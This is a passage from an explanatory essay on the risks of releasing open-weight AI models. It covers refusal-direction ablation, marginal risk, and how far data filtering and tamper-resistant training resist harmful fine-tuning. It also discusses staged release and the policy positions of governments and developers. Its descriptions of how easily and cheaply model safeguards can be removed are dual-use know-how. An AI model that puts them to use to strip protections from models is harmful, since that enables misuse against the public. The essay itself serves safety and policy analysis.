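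Arditi and colleagues made a similar argument for publishing their work on the refusal direction. They acknowledged that the work made safeguards slightly easier to remove, but said it didn't substantially change the risk of releasing weights because people could already remove refusals by fine-tuning.

The technique's popularity is evidence against this claim. One of the two labels Casper searched for on Hugging Face comes from "ablated" and refers to removing the refusal direction. If fine-tuning had been just as convenient, fewer people would have bothered with a new method. But his total combines the two labels, and nobody knows how many of these models people would have made without the technique. Arditi and colleagues were probably right about determined attackers, who already had other options, but their claim is less convincing for hobbyists, who could now make and share modified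 models with less effort.

### Marginal risk

Both defences of publication rely on the idea of marginal risk, which also dominates the debate about releasing weights. The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, older open models, search engines and other tools:

$$\text{marginal risk} = \text{risk with the release} - \text{risk without it}$$

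If an open model gives dangerous advice that anyone can find in a library, the advice adds almost nothing to the risk. Tests that only show that a model can produce something harmful don't account for this. But how much risk a model adds depends heavily on what it is compared with, and Tse and colleagues say that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with the alternatives.

A fair assessment of an open model's risk compares what a person could get out of it with what they could actually get out of a closed model. Comparing only the models' abilities can be misleading. The closed model may contain just as much information about a dangerous subject, but a user has to get past its refusals and filters without the company noticing. These safeguards sometimes fail, so it would also be wrong to assume that a user could get nothing.

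OpenAI made this kind of comparison before it released gpt-oss. Its researchers fine-tuned the larger model for dangerous tasks in biology and hacking, to see what a capable attacker might achieve. OpenAI reported that the fine-tuned model stayed below its threshold for high capability and performed worse than o3, one of its closed models at the time. The fine-tuned model may have been slightly better at biology than existing open models. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* found no other developer of a leading open-weight model that had reported such a test before release. OpenAI's result was reassuring, but it came from the company that wanted to release the model, and attackers may find better methods later.

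Small marginal risks can also add up to a large one, as Bengio and colleagues warn. Suppose everyone accepts any release that raises the yearly risk of a serious attack by no more than 5%. If ten releases each raise it by 5% from its current level, the risk ends up 63% higher (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though every release passed the test. Each new open model also becomes part of the comparison for the next one, so a developer can truthfully say its model adds little to what is already available, partly because other developers released their models on the same grounds.

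To avoid this, someone has to track total risk as well as the risk from each release. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the overall trend in capabilities should change their threshold for releasing weights.

### How capability changes the comparison

Removing a model's refusals doesn't add to its knowledge, so a model with little information about a dangerous subject will comply with requests but give bad advice. Losing these safeguards matters more as models become more capable. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards grows with model size.

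Bengio and colleagues suggest that the benefits of releasing weights may outweigh the added risk when a model isn't capable enough to be dangerous, depending on how much risk decision-makers will accept. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one, because more people can misuse it, in more settings, with less oversight. They also recommend judging the model by what a well-resourced attacker could get it to do after fine-tuning, rather than by how it behaves on release.

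Few people can afford the hardware to run and fine-tune the largest models, which at first limits the threat mainly to well-funded groups. This protection weakens as hardware gets cheaper and smaller models acquire the same abilities.

Open models can also help defenders. A hospital or small company can run one on its own computers to look for weaknesses in its software, without sending sensitive data to anyone else. Tse and colleagues say that whether this reduces the overall risk depends on whether defenders can adapt faster than capabilities improve and spread to attackers. Defenders have some time to prepare, because they can see what a leading closed model can do before an open model catches up. If open models catch up in only three months, many organisations won't have time to replace vulnerable software.

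The research gains, like the risks, should be judged by what each new release adds. Researchers can keep studying refusal directions, adversarial suffixes and steering in the models they already have, and the LessWrong analysis found that very little safety research needed anything available only at the frontier. A new open-weight model therefore adds less to research than the total value of work on open models might suggest.

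Releasing a newer model's weights can still help research, because small, old models can't answer every question about newer ones, especially about long reasoning or how models behave when a prompt looks like a test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, whose release in January 2025 let independent researchers study a reasoning model close to the frontier. But releasing weights gives everyone access, when most of this work requires access for only a few hundred skilled researchers.

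### Filtering data and resisting tampering

Several groups have tried to build safeguards that survive after release. They often measure success by the number of fine-tuning steps that a safeguard withstands, where a step is one update to the weights based on a small batch of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* gives these rough figures:

| Safeguard | Steps of harmful fine-tuning resisted |
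|---|---|
| Standard safety fine-tuning and unlearning | Dozens |
| The best tamper-resistant training, as tested by other researchers | Several hundred |
| Filtering dangerous material out of the training data | Thousands |

Unlearning means training a finished model to lose particular knowledge. It often hides the knowledge without removing it, and a little further training can bring it back. Tamper-resistant methods try to prevent this recovery, for example by simulating an attacker's fine-tuning during training and teaching the model to withstand it.

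Developers often report that these defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. In other researchers' tests, the limit was several hundred training steps. A step usually covers several examples, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Still, defences against jailbreaks also did worse when outsiders attacked them. Defences that last longer tend to make the model less knowledgeable and less fluent.

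Filtering the training data works better because the model never learns the dangerous material. In 2025, Casper and researchers from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford removed text related to biological hazards before training a model. In his talk, Casper said this made the model about ten times more resistant to harmful fine-tuning than earlier methods applied after training. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents.

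Filtering training data seems to work for broad areas of technical knowledge, but not for narrow scientific topics or general tendencies such as using toxic language. OpenAI's filtering for gpt-oss reportedly had little effect, so results depend on how the filtering is done. Hacking is particularly difficult to address because defending a system requires much of the same knowledge as attacking it.

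Researchers found that a filtered model could still answer questions about biological threats when they gave it a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. The circuit-breaker method helped prevent this in the original model, but tampering could disable it. A filtered model that can search the web might find the missing material itself, though it may be worse than a model with expert knowledge at knowing what to look for.

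Even thousands of fine-tuning steps may not be much of an obstacle, since *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* estimates that they may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. An attacker would still need suitable training data, and nobody knows how hard that is to obtain. Filtering could be a serious barrier if the data is rare or takes expert knowledge to write, but it could become a minor inconvenience if someone publishes a good dataset.

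Filtering is one of the safeguards that restrict research the least. Outside researchers can't study how a model handles the knowledge that was filtered out, but they could still run most of the experiments described earlier.

Few developers report using these methods. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* looked at the documentation for ten of the most downloaded open-weight models from 2025. The documentation for six models mentioned filtering or otherwise selecting data for safety, and the documentation for one mentioned testing against harmful fine-tuning. None mentioned tamper-resistant training or staged release.

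### Staged and restricted release

Staged release is an option between publishing the weights immediately and keeping them private forever. The developer gives access to progressively larger groups and looks for problems before each expansion. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then more people got access through Z.AI's servers, and the company published the weights only after finishing its safety tests.

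Their framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the remaining risk is broadly acceptable, even if people modify the model. The developer can publish the weights.
- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with further precautions. The developer can restrict the model to approved researchers and auditors, release it in stages, or offer it through its own servers while considering whether to publish the weights.
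- **Red:** the model has crossed a line for unacceptable danger. The developer suspends or postpones the release.

Staged release helps only if the developer is willing to stop before publishing the weights, because the earlier precautions don't limit what people can do after that. Early testers may also miss dangers that become apparent only when thousands of people modify the model.

For the most capable models, giving access only to approved researchers would preserve many of the benefits for safety research. If researchers download the weights, however, one leak is enough to make them public. Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers in February 2023, and someone leaked the weights within about two weeks. Structured access, which keeps the weights on the developer's servers, reduces this risk but gives the developer more control over which experiments researchers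 can run.

Withholding the weights seems the best compromise for a model whose misuse could cause mass casualties, provided that outsiders get real access to its internals. The research case for publishing the weights is stronger when developers refuse this access.

### Positions on open weights

In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights. It didn't rule out future restrictions, and recommended that the government collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act. Its conclusion was reasonable for the models of the time, but today's open models are far more capable.

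The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says developers should evaluate the risks before releasing weights, including what happens when someone fine-tunes the model and removes its protections, but it doesn't call for a general ban either. Özcan and colleagues similarly argue that openness should depend on demonstrated safety, with more restricted release for models that haven't met the standard. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, whereas the NTIA had wanted stronger evidence of danger before the government imposed restrictions.

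Tse and colleagues accept that some models may be too dangerous to release, even though an open-weight developer helped write their framework. But they recommend an overall judgement instead of a numerical test, and acknowledge that people may reach different conclusions about the same model. They also leave out the risk of AI systems escaping human control, because they found no substantial evidence that open release increases it.

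Much of the concern in the US Congress has been about Chinese developers rather than openness itself. In April 2025, the House select committee on China called DeepSeek a profound threat to national security. It accused the company of sending Americans' data to China and manipulating answers to suit the Communist Party, and said it had probably copied the abilities of American models. The charge about data applies to DeepSeek's own app, since a business that runs the downloaded model on its own servers can keep its data there. Political bias can remain in the weights wherever the model runs. Broad restrictions on Chinese models would also affect safety research, which relies heavily on Qwen.

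Other American policymakers see open weights as a way to compete with China. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, encouraged American companies to develop and release open-weight models.

Developers disagree too, and some have changed their positions. In 2024, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and would stop a few companies from gaining too much power. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. Özcan and colleagues criticise Meta for publishing its Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

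OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 for more safety tests. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, pointed out that the company couldn't take the weights back once they were released. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced stronger security to make Claude's private weights harder to steal.

One company's caution has limited effect if another releases a similar model. Özcan and colleagues note that no common standard prevents a developer from publishing weights that a competitor would consider too dangerous to release.
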